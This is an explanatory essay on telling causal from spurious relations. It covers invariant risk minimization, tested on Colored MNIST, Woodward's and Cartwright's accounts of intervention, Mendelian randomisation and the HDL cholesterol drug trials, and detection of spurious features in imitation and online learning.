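The condition after the comma excludes any representation for which no single classifier is best in every environment. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) minimizes the same sum without this condition.

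This problem is too hard to solve directly, since checking the condition means solving another optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

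If the slope is not zero in some environment, scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error there, so the model is not optimal for that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for a nonzero slope.

The two-feature example shows how IRM differs from invariant causal prediction. For a prediction of the form aX₁ + bX₂ with squared error, the penalty in environments A and B is zero for four pairs of weights (a, b): (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, ½) and (−½, ½). Of these, (½, ½) has the smallest error, so IRM gives as much weight to the effect of the target as to its cause. When C is added, only (0, 0) and (1, 0) remain, and IRM correctly uses X₁ alone. Invariant causal prediction could identify X₁ from A and B because it reports only the features common to all stable sets. IRM selects the stable predictor with the smallest error, and it cannot discard an effect of the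 target until some environment makes that effect unstable.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each image 0 if the digit was between 0 and 4 and 1 if it was between 5 and 9, then switched a random 25% of the labels. Next, they coloured each image red or green according to its label, so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The digit is therefore a cause of the label, and the colour is an effect of it.

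| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the colours were reversed. IRM came within about six percentage points of a program given no colour information, even though the training environments differed by only ten percentage points in how reliable the colour was.

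Later tests were less favourable. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, swapped the roles of digit and colour, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and the digit had the unstable one. The problem is formally the same, but IRMv1's failures were clearer. The method's success therefore depends partly on how easily a network can learn each feature, which has nothing to do with causation.

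*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a version in which each label had two colours. In one trial, the two colours appeared in a ratio of 60:40 in one training environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a program trained on grey images worked perfectly. This result is unsurprising if the labels had no colours in common, because each colour would then have identified its label without error in both environments, and the relation between colour and label would have been perfectly stable.

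### How many environments, and how different?

Two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but theory suggests that harder problems need more. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a relation that IRM finds invariant in training will be invariant everywhere if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments. Here d is the number of measured features and r is the number of independent dimensions the representation keeps. With ten features and a five-dimensional representation, the formula gives seven environments.

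*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that, in a linear model, IRM discards the spurious features if the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions and vary enough. Otherwise there is a predictor that uses spurious features, meets the IRM condition in training and has a lower training error than the best predictor without them. IRM will then select the wrong predictor, however much data is available. The paper also shows that a non-linear model can come very close to meeting the condition in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model once the test data differ enough from the training data.

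Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach the same count in a related linear Gaussian model, where the strength of the relation between the target and its spurious effects depends on the environment. The invariant features can almost always be identified if these strengths vary in every spurious dimension, which requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. Colour is a single dimension, so this result fits the success with two environments. The condition is sufficient, and Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

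They prove that no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the strengths are identical in all environments. In their model, the environments themselves are then identical, but environments A and B show that the difficulty remains even if the environments differ in other respects. X₂ depends on Y in the same way in both, and the average of X₁ and X₂ is exactly as stable as X₁ and predicts the target better. More observations from A and B would only make the estimate of that stability more precise.

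The size of the differences matters as well. Once the environments vary in every spurious dimension, the total number of observations needed in the model of Zhou and colleagues is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the data needed, and dividing the same data among more environments does not help. In their own version of Colored MNIST, they compared training environments in which colour was equally reliable with environments in which its reliability differed greatly. They measured accuracy on the group of images that each program classified worst:

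| Method | Colour equally reliable | Colour reliability very different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54% | 76% |
| IRM | 61% | 84% |

More varied environments improved both methods by over 20 percentage points, while switching from ordinary training to IRM added only seven or eight. For this task, at least, collecting different data helped more than changing the method. Whether invariant methods also predict better in practice is a separate question.

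Even when the data are sufficient to determine the answer, finding it may take a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a certain related problem is as hard as they assume. In simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as much data as exhaustive search. The hardness result concerns worst cases and depends on an unproven assumption, but it suggests that invariant causal prediction's slow search through every set of variables may sometimes be unavoidable.

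### Hidden confounders

So far, the data have included all the parents of the target. If one is missing, the guarantee of invariant causal prediction can fail, and the method can report a false cause. Suppose a researcher has records of rain and of the perfect barometer's readings from the dry and wet climates, but no record of air pressure. The empty set of predictors fails the invariance test because rain is more common in the wet climate. The set containing the barometer reading passes because the reading's relation to rain is the same in both climates. Every set that passes contains the reading, so the method reports the barometer as a cause of rain.

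The error comes from the assumption about the target's mechanism. The two climates differ in air pressure, which causes rain, and when the data omit pressure, this difference amounts to a change in how rain comes about. If the data included pressure, the set with only pressure and the set with only the barometer reading would both pass. These sets share no feature, so the report would be empty, which is unhelpful but not false. With the barometer that errs on 10% of days and no record of pressure, no set would pass, and the researcher could tell that some assumption was wrong.

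In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) identify which kinds of hidden variable cause problems in the case where the environments do not act on the hidden variables.

A hidden variable between a feature and the target (X → H → Y) is harmless because X takes the place of H as a parent, and its relation to the target remains stable. A hidden common cause of a feature and the target is also harmless if the feature does not affect the target. Under the same restriction, an environment that disturbed only the barometer would leave the rain unchanged, so the empty set would pass and the method would report no parents. In a simulation with eight recorded features, two targets and hidden variables of both kinds, a version of the method recovered the correct parents in 92% of 50 runs.

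The difficult case is a feature that causes the target and also shares a hidden cause with it. Suppose H is hidden and has variance 1, and

X := H + noise with variance v

Y := X + H

Raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit. But a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1.5 when v is 1 and 1.25 when v is 3, because X predicts H better when there is less noise. The relation between X and Y is therefore unstable even though X is the only recorded cause. The empty set also fails because the variance of Y rises from 5 to 7, so the usual test rejects every set.

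A weaker kind of stability survives, which Borriero and colleagues call *weak invariance*. The equation for the target and the distribution of everything it leaves out remain the same, but the omitted part may now correlate with the feature. Peters and colleagues show how to use this. Instead of fitting a regression, they look for a number γ such that Y − γX has the same distribution in every environment. In the example, the variance of Y − γX is

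(2 − γ)² + (1 − γ)² · v

which is the same for both values of v only if γ = 1, the true effect. Since γ = 0 does not work, X must be a cause. With many features the search for such numbers becomes very demanding, because regression no longer finds them.

The environment serves as what statisticians call an *instrument*, a variable that affects the feature, reaches the target only through the feature and is independent of the hidden causes. The climates are not valid instruments, because they affect rain through the pressure and not through the barometer. Data on readings and rain alone would not reveal this, so an investigator has to know how the environments came to differ or create the difference themselves.

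## What must an action do to count as a test of causation?

Moving a barometer's needle by hand can show that the reading does not cause rain, but only if the person moves it in the right way. If someone looks up the air pressure each morning and sets the needle to match, rain will still follow low readings. Philosophers needed several attempts to define the right way.

### Agency theories

Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave an influential answer in 1993. In their *agency theory*, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. It is effective if freely bringing about A would raise the probability of B. If doing so would leave that probability unchanged, A is a spurious cause. A low barometer reading is therefore a spurious cause of rain, because freely pushing the needle to "low" doesn't change the chance of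 rain.

Menzies and Price wanted to define causation without using causal terms. They argued that everyone knows from early childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, and that this experience does not require the concept of a cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which a free action can mislead. In the first, an experimenter watches the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match. This action is free, whether "free" means uncoerced or uncaused. Rain would still follow low readings, so a theory that requires only a free action would wrongly count the reading as a cause of rain. In the second, a doctor chooses which patients receive a drug without regard to their health. The drug itself does nothing, but patients who take a pill feel more hopeful and recover more often, so taking the drug predicts recovery. Even a completely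 free action can mislead if it is connected to other causes of the target, as both of these are.

### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward dropped the reference to freedom and described the connections directly. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a process I an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

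1. I changes the value of X for some individual, and nothing else contributes to the change. A variable "animal" with the values trout, kitten and raven violates this condition, because nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten.
2. According to the hypothesis under test, this change in X should change Y. Suppose every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket is a dime, and someone proposes that being in the pocket makes a coin a dime. Putting another dime in the pocket does not test this, but putting in a penny does.
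3. I affects Y only through X, and the same holds for anything that causes I. The doctor's pill violates this condition because it also affects recovery through hope. So does lowering the air pressure in order to lower the barometer reading.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y. A drug trial violates this condition if the treated patients happen to be healthier than the others from the start, even if nobody intended it.

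An intervention on X may change causes of Y that lie on the path from X to Y. If a drug works by killing a bacterium, treated patients will have fewer bacteria, and this does not invalidate the experiment.

To test the barometer, Woodward suggests using a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then moving the dial there and nailing it in place. As long as the generator is causally independent of the air pressure, the settings will not follow the weather. None of the conditions requires a human, so a natural process can also count as an intervention, in what scientists call a natural experiment.

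The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a later version of the conditions, which requires the intervention to cut X off from all its usual causes, as the nail does. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied what researchers can learn from weaker, "soft" interventions. If researchers give people random sums of money on top of their earnings, income still depends on education and work. But the random sums depend on neither, so comparing people who received different sums can show what extra income does.

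Changing one variable at a time can still miss a cause. In the earlier example, P raised Y directly and lowered it by the same amount through Q, so P's total effect was zero and no intervention on P alone would change Y. P's direct effect appears only if an experimenter holds Q fixed with a separate intervention while changing P. Geneticists meet the same difficulty when switching off a gene activates a backup. They can switch off the backup, then vary the main gene and see whether the trait changes.

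### Surviving changes in the background

Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* if it would continue to hold as other conditions change, and he distinguishes two kinds of change. Changes in *background conditions* affect quantities that do not appear in the generalisation. For Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², these include the colour and electric charge of the masses. The second kind affects quantities that do appear in it, here the masses and the distance between them, and includes changes produced by interventions. The law continues to hold under both kinds of change.

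Only survival under interventions on its own variables distinguishes a causal generalisation from an accidental or merely predictive one. Surviving background changes is weak evidence of causation, because even accidental generalisations survive many of them. Woodward's example is "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which would still have been true if Mars had been in a different position or China had had a different leader. The relation between a barometer reading and storms would also survive both changes. But putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime, and turning the barometer's dial does not bring a storm.

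The generalisation must also relate changes in one quantity to changes in another. "Men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant" would remain true however many men took the pills. It is not causal, because a man who stopped taking them would not become pregnant either.

Woodward requires a causal generalisation to survive only some interventions on its own variables, so invariance comes in degrees. For example, the ideal gas law describes how heating a gas at constant volume raises its pressure, but it becomes inaccurate at very high pressures. A causal relation also doesn't have to survive every background change, such as a change in the share of patients who carry the gene that a drug needs to work.

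Moving from a dry climate to a wet one is a background change for the relation between the barometer's reading and rain. It changes how often the reading is low, but only by changing the pressure, which also affects rain. The perfect barometer's relation to rain could therefore stay the same after the move without being causal. Invariant causal prediction can infer more from such comparisons only because it adds assumptions about how the environments differ.

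### Cartwright's two theorems

Is surviving interventions both necessary and sufficient for a relation to be causal? The philosopher Nancy Cartwright found that the answer depends on what "intervention", "invariance" and "causal" mean. Cartwright, in *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, defines each term in two ways and proves results for systems that are deterministic and linear. A *causal law* in such a system gives an effect as a weighted sum of its causes. An equation is *causally correct* if it records one of these laws, and an equation can be true without being causally correct. Let z be the fall in air pressure, x the fall in a perfect barometer's needle and y the rainfall, in units that make the laws simple:

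x := z

y := z

The equation y = x is always true in this system, but it is not causally correct.

Cartwright first considers a version of intervention that changes the laws themselves. To test x, she compares the original system with others in which x has a fixed value. In those systems, the laws that determined x no longer hold, and neither do laws that connect the causes of x to its effects through x. An equation is invariant in x if it is true in all these systems, whatever the fixed value. If x is fixed at 5, the equation y = z is still true, but y = x fails unless z is 5.

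Her first theorem states that a true equation is causally correct if and only if it is invariant in all the variables on its right-hand side, separately and in every combination. Like Woodward, she requires invariance in the equation's own variables. The incorrect equation y = x survives any intervention on z, because changing the pressure changes both the reading and the rain.

A correct equation for y still holds when an intervention fixes a cause of y, because the intervention removes the laws that determined that cause but leaves the law by which it affects y. Cartwright also shows that an incorrect equation fails under some intervention, because deriving it requires a law that the intervention would remove. Deriving y = x, for example, requires the law x := z, which no longer holds once x is fixed. She must also assume that quantities are related only when causal laws make them so. This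 is a strong form of Reichenbach's principle, and it excludes coincidences like Sober's sea levels and bread prices.

In the other version, the laws stay the same and only values change. Each variable has a cause of its own, u, which can take any value whatever the others are:

z := u_z

x := z + u_x

y := z + u_y

An intervention on x, such as a push on the needle, is now a change in u_x that leaves every other u the same. With this definition, invariance no longer identifies causes. The equation y = x + u_y − u_x follows from the laws, so it remains true after any such intervention, although x does not cause y. Causally correct equations also remain true, so invariance is necessary but not sufficient for an equation to be causally correct.

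Cartwright therefore replaces invariance with the correct prediction of changes. If the three u's are independent and have equal variance, a regression of rainfall on the reading gives

y = ½x + remainder

Suppose someone pushes the needle down by one unit. The regression predicts half a unit more rain, but the rainfall does not change. Her second theorem is that a regression equation gives the correct causal weights if and only if it correctly predicts how the target changes after any intervention of this kind on any of its features. The equation may omit some causes, as long as the weights of those it includes are right.

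This test can go wrong if anything else changes at the same time. If the pressure happened to fall by one unit whenever someone pushed the needle down by one, the reading would fall by two units and the rainfall would rise by one, as the incorrect regression predicts. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know that every other outside cause had stayed the same, including causes nobody had thought of.

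Cartwright concludes that people have emphasized manipulation too much. A test of causation needs the right kind of variation, which can occur without anyone producing it. People who choose values arbitrarily can still fail to produce it. She admits that she does not know how to tell whether the treatment in a real experiment changes a causal law or only the value of an outside cause.

### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

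Economists met this problem much earlier. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it would continue to hold if other parts of the system changed. His example was the relation between how far a driver presses a car's accelerator and the car's top speed on a flat, dry road. Careful tests could measure this relation precisely, but it would no longer hold once some part of the engine changed. The laws that govern the parts are more autonomous.

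Pearl's structural equations are meant to be autonomous in this sense, so that an intervention can replace one equation and leave the rest alone. Fitting the data is not enough to make them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, which with simple numbers becomes

Y := X + U

Z := X + Y + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = 2X + (U + V). If U and V can't be observed, the original pair of equations and the rewritten pair imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. Read as causal claims, however, the original pair implies that raising Y by one unit would raise Z by one unit, while the rewritten pair implies that it would have no effect on Z. Intervening on Y would therefore distinguish between the two pairs.

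In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Suppose unemployment is 5%, minus half a point for each point of inflation above what people expected. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 4% in years when inflation is 4%. A government that relied on this pattern might hold inflation at 6% and hope for 3% unemployment. But people would come to expect 6%, and unemployment would return to 5%.

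Under Woodward's conditions, the new policy is not an intervention on inflation with respect to unemployment, because it also affects unemployment through people's expectations. A single unexpected rise in inflation would be closer to an intervention, and in this model it would lower unemployment. The relation between inflation and unemployment in the records is causal, but it would not hold under the policy that the government based on it.

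### Circularity and causes that nobody can manipulate

Woodward's conditions use causal terms. An intervention must *cause* a change in X and must not *affect* Y by another route. Critics object that explaining causation this way is circular.

Woodward accepts that his account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, as Menzies and Price had hoped. But he denies that this makes it viciously circular. To find out whether X causes Y, a researcher needs to know how the intervention is related to X and to the other causes of Y, but she does not already need to know whether X causes Y. For example, she can know that a random number generator does not affect the weather without knowing whether barometers do. If the circularity were vicious, nobody could learn about causes by experiment. This seems a good reply, though it implies that experiments can only extend existing causal knowledge,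 because a researcher who knew nothing about causes could not recognise an intervention.

The account also conflicts with some other theories about what counts as a cause, so it is not empty. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, the account counts the failure to water as a cause, because watering would have saved the plant. Under theories that require a cause to transfer energy or momentum to its effect, the omission is not a cause.

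Another objection concerns causes that nobody can manipulate. Menzies and Price's example is the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They replied that the earthquake resembles situations people can control, such as seismologists' simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small model can look right and still leave out processes that matter at full scale. The model resembles the earthquake in the required sense only if the same causes operate in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation that Menzies and Price wanted to define.

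Woodward has an easier reply, because his interventions need no agent and may not have to be physically possible. Any process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might also pull directly on the oceans and so violate the third condition. But we can still use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change if only the moon's pull changed, and Woodward considers that sufficient.

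The objection is harder to answer when it is unclear what the change would be. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin hold that claims about unmanipulable causes are defective or unclear. Writers in this debate give race and gender as examples, among others. Woodward's conditions give a similar result for the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. A defender of Woodward's theory can replace this claim with one about the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment, which someone could in principle alter. Readers who find the original claim obviously true will consider this a weakness of the theory. They can instead follow Pearl and set the variable in the equations without asking how the change could come about.

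Cartwright has objected that interventionists mistake one way of testing causal claims for what those claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a causal claim concerns what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out, and that observational data can also be evidence for this.

### Why randomisation works

A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. Experimenters therefore compare groups, which must not differ in other causes of recovery. If a random number generator determines who receives the drug, its output does not depend on anyone's health, so the treated patients start out, on average, no healthier than the others. In the formulas given earlier for the barometer, randomising X makes P(Z = z | X = x) equal to P(Z = z). The weights for seeing and setting are then the same, so P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y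 | do(X = x)). This holds for every cause Z that the treatment does not affect, so the experimenter need not measure the confounders or even know what they are.

In a single trial, the groups can still differ by chance. If half of all patients smoke, the share of smokers will typically differ by about 7 percentage points between two groups of 100, but by only 0.7 points between two groups of 10,000. Statisticians allow for such differences in the margin of error.

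Randomisation ensures Woodward's fourth condition, apart from these chance differences, and part of the third, because the causes of the generator's output do not affect recovery. It does not ensure the rest. If many patients do not take their pills, the trial tests the effect of being assigned the drug, not of taking it. To keep patients' hopes from affecting the result, experimenters give the control group an identical dummy pill and conceal who has received which.

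Even then, a drug may act on the body in several ways. This matters a great deal if the question is about the effect of changing a particular quantity in the blood, but not if it is about the effect of the drug itself.

### HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. The HDL relation is stable, and *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports it in four groups of people whom researchers had followed over time in the United States, Denmark and Sweden. The middle column below gives the odds ratio for a heart attack per additional milligram of HDL cholesterol per decilitre of blood. A value below 1 means lower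 odds, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | HDL as observed | HDL raised by a gene variant |
|---|---|---|
| Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 (0.86–1.07) |
| Copenhagen | 0.98 (0.98–0.99) | 1.09 (0.95–1.26) |
| Malmö | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.82 (0.66–1.01) |
| Framingham | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) | 1.17 (1.00–1.37) |
| Combined (with two further groups for the gene) | 0.98 (0.97–0.98) | 1.02 (0.95–1.09) |

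The right-hand column comes from a natural experiment. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits, so a variant that raises HDL cholesterol can act as an intervention on it. Researchers call this method *Mendelian randomisation*. The variant serves as an instrument, so it must not affect heart attacks except through HDL cholesterol.

Voight and colleagues tested whether HDL cholesterol protects the heart by using a variant of the LIPG gene that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had more HDL cholesterol but did not differ detectably from other people in LDL cholesterol, blood pressure, weight, diabetes or several other risk factors. If HDL cholesterol protected the heart as much as the observed relation suggested, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack, which is an odds ratio of 0.87. In 20 studies with 20,913 heart attack patients and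 95,407 other people, the odds ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11 that just excludes the predicted value.

They then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL cholesterol but have no detectable effect on LDL cholesterol or triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. A rise of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol was associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 in observational data, but 0.93 when the rise came from these variants. The interval for the genetic estimate, 0.68 to 1.26, excludes the observational estimate of 0.62 but not a smaller benefit.

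The same method did find an effect for LDL cholesterol. A one-standard-deviation rise in LDL cholesterol due to genetic variants was associated with an odds ratio of 2.13 for heart attack, compared with 1.54 in the observational data. This makes it less likely that the method could not detect effects on heart attacks.

Six other variants that raised HDL cholesterol were associated with fewer heart attacks. All six also affected LDL cholesterol or triglycerides, so they did not meet the requirement of acting only through HDL cholesterol. One was a variant of the gene for CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. Findings about such variants had helped persuade drug companies to develop CETP inhibitors, as *Unravelling HDL* describes.

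#### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large trial. The ILLUMINATE trial randomised 15,067 patients at high risk to take atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. It also lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25%. In the observational data of Voight and colleagues, the odds ratio for a heart attack was 0.70 for every 15 milligrams per decilitre of additional HDL cholesterol. Extending that relation to a rise of 34 milligrams gives an odds ratio of about 0.45, which is less than half the usual odds.

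Instead, the patients on torcetrapib had 25% more major cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths, and the trial stopped early, in December 2006. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for events and 0.4 for deaths.

Randomisation made this a sound test of torcetrapib, but not of HDL cholesterol. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These changes could have harmed patients regardless of their HDL cholesterol, so torcetrapib violated Woodward's third condition. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* attributes these changes to hormonal stimulation that does not depend on blocking CETP. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure even in rats, which have no CETP.

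*High-Density Lipoprotein*, which reports the result in rats, nevertheless argues that side effects could not explain the failure, because they would have had to cancel an enormous expected benefit. On the figures above, they would have had to almost triple the odds of an event to turn 0.45 into 1.25. The rise in blood pressure seems too small for that, but nobody knew how much harm the hormonal changes had done. The trial therefore could not show whether raising HDL cholesterol was useless or whether side effects had outweighed its benefit.

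#### The later trials

Later drugs mattered because they did not share these side effects. Dalcetrapib came closest to changing HDL cholesterol alone. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that it raised HDL cholesterol by 31–40% without changing LDL cholesterol. It also did not raise blood pressure as torcetrapib had, yet it did not reduce cardiovascular events. Voight and colleagues add that niacin and hormone replacement therapy had also raised HDL cholesterol in trials without the expected benefit. These treatments have different side effects, so it is unlikely that all of them cancelled a real benefit.

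One CETP inhibitor, anacetrapib, did help. In the 2017 REVEAL trial of over 30,000 patients, it roughly doubled HDL cholesterol and reduced major coronary events by 9%. But it also lowered LDL and related forms of cholesterol by about enough to account for the whole benefit.

Doctors and companies now present the newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, mainly as a way to lower LDL cholesterol. *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL* (Buzby, 2025) reports a conference talk that recommended the approach for high-risk patients who cannot reach their LDL targets. The drug's maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), says its outcome trial, PREVAIL, has randomised over 9,500 patients. *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* (MarketBeat) reports that the company expects an interim review in early 2027 and cites 21% fewer events over one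 year in an earlier trial. A clear success in PREVAIL would not show that HDL cholesterol protects the heart, because obicetrapib lowers LDL cholesterol by over 40%, which could itself explain the benefit.

Genetic and drug evidence do not always agree so well. Lipoprotein(a) is another cholesterol-carrying particle, and in the data of Voight and colleagues, a variant that raises it was associated with a 72% higher risk of heart attack. Campbell (2026) notes in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* that genetics had long supported it as a cause. But the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that when the drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 people with cardiovascular disease, events did not fall significantly. One possible explanation is that a gene variant acts from birth, while the trial treated people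 who were already ill, so the two may have tested different interventions.

The same caution applies to HDL. Voight and colleagues conclude only that *some* ways of raising HDL cholesterol do not prevent heart attacks. The amount of cholesterol in HDL particles may be a poor measure of what the particles do, such as removing cholesterol from cells. In one study they cite, people whose HDL removed more cholesterol in a laboratory test had less coronary artery disease. This is again an observed relation, and they propose testing it with gene variants that change how HDL works.

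## How does exploration expose a spurious feature?

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Engineers film the road and the dashboard while an expert drives, then train a neural network to predict from each picture whether she is braking. The network does well on the recordings but drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light is an effect of braking.

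Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard ahead. A hazard remains into the next second with probability 0.9, and a new one appears on a clear road with probability 0.02, so the driver brakes in a sixth of all seconds. Each picture shows the light as it was one second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" agrees with the driver about 97% of the time, because it is wrong only when a hazard has just appeared or just gone. If the network can tell whether there is a hazard in only 95% of the pictures, the light is the better predictor. But if the network relies on the light when it drives, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

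There are three ways to break the correlation between the light and the hazards. The learner can go where the correlation is different, such as streets where people dart across and only half of the hazards last into the next second. It can act against the usual pattern by tapping the brake at random moments and asking the expert each time what she would do. Or someone can control the light by wiring it to a switch and flicking the switch at random while the expert drives.

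| What the learner does | Chance that the expert brakes, light on | Chance that the expert brakes, light off |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the original recordings | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Goes to streets with brief hazards | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Taps the brake at random | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Has someone flick the light at random | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Only the switch is an intervention on the light. A tap on the brake turns the light on through its usual cause, but it also slows the car, which may change the hazards ahead. The tap can therefore affect the expert's decision without going through the light, which violates Woodward's third condition. The table relies on the assumption that the taps are too short to affect the decision this way, and a learner would have to know this before drawing the same conclusion from taps as from the switch.

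Going to other streets does not change the driver, the pedal or the light. The fall from 0.90 to 0.50 shows that the relation is unstable, but a causal relation can also weaken when conditions change, as the drug's effect did in populations with fewer carriers of the gene.

### Tracking a correlation that changes

Javed and colleagues developed a method for learners whose conditions change over time. In *online learning*, a program takes one example at a time, makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and adjusts itself. Methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) need data from several environments at once, which an online learner may not have. Seasonal changes, for instance, are useful but happen months apart.

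Javed and colleagues instead track each feature over time. A feature f is either present (1) or absent (0), and it is spurious if the average of the target when the feature is present, E[Y | f = 1], slowly changes. Nobody has to tell the learner when a change occurs or what caused it.

The learner predicts the target with a weighted sum of the features, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ. After each example, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error on that example. If a feature's relation to the target is constant, its weight should settle near a fixed value. If the relation keeps changing, the weight keeps moving to follow it. Javed and colleagues therefore measure how much each weight varies, using a running mean u and a running variance v. Whenever the feature is present, the updates are

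u_new = α · u_old + (1 − α) · w

v_new = β · v_old + (1 − β) · (w − u_new) · (w − u_old)

When the feature is absent, the mean and variance don't change. With α = 0.999, the mean covers roughly the last thousand times the feature was present, and with β = 0.9999, the variance covers roughly the last ten thousand. The product in the second line equals α(w − u_old)², so it is never negative and is large when the weight is far from its recent average.

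The learner also multiplies each feature by a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at one half. After 500,000 steps, it begins lowering the masks of features with above-average variance and raising the others. A feature whose mask reaches zero no longer affects the prediction. Because the rule compares features with one another, it would lower some masks even if no features were spurious, unless all the variances were equal.

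Javed and colleagues compare this procedure to the scientific method, which rejects hypotheses that contradict the data and provisionally keeps the rest. They do not call the remaining features causal. They reserve "true causal model" for a model that predicts the target correctly over the complete distribution of the data, which a learner that has seen only part of the world cannot check.

### Online Colored MNIST

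Javed and colleagues tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST presented as a stream of examples. In the first experiment, the learner receives twelve features that encode the digit and the colour instead of images. Alternating periods replace the two training environments, with the colour matching the label 80% of the time in some periods and 90% in others. The chance of a switch at each step is 0.01%, so a period lasts 10,000 steps on average. After a million steps, the learner stops learning and is tested in an unseen part of the world, where the colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

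| Method | Accuracy in the part seen | Accuracy in the unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85% | 10% |
| IRM, using only the latest example | 85% | 10% |
| IRM, told which period each example comes from | 75% | 75% |
| Tracking the variance of the weights | 75% | 75% |

A learner would get these figures by using the colour alone or the digit alone. The colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average during learning and 10% in the test. The digit does so 75% of the time in both, because a quarter of the labels are switched, as in the original. Tracking the variance therefore did as well as IRM without information about the periods.

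The method failed when Javed and colleagues stored 500,000 examples and drew from them at random. The variances no longer singled out the colour features. In shuffled data, the colour matches the label about 85% of the time in every stretch, so there is no change in the correlation to shift the weight on colour. The learner's only information about the environments was the order of the examples, which shuffling removed. IRM also scored 85% and 10% when it drew random examples from a store that size.

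A second experiment used images, so the network had to construct its own features. It changed some of its connections at random and kept a change if it reduced either the prediction error or the total variance of the weights. The periods also differed more, with the colour matching the label 76% of the time in one kind of period and 99% in the other. The method reached 69% accuracy in both the seen and the unseen part. The two best versions of IRM, again given information about the periods, reached 64% and 63% in the unseen part.

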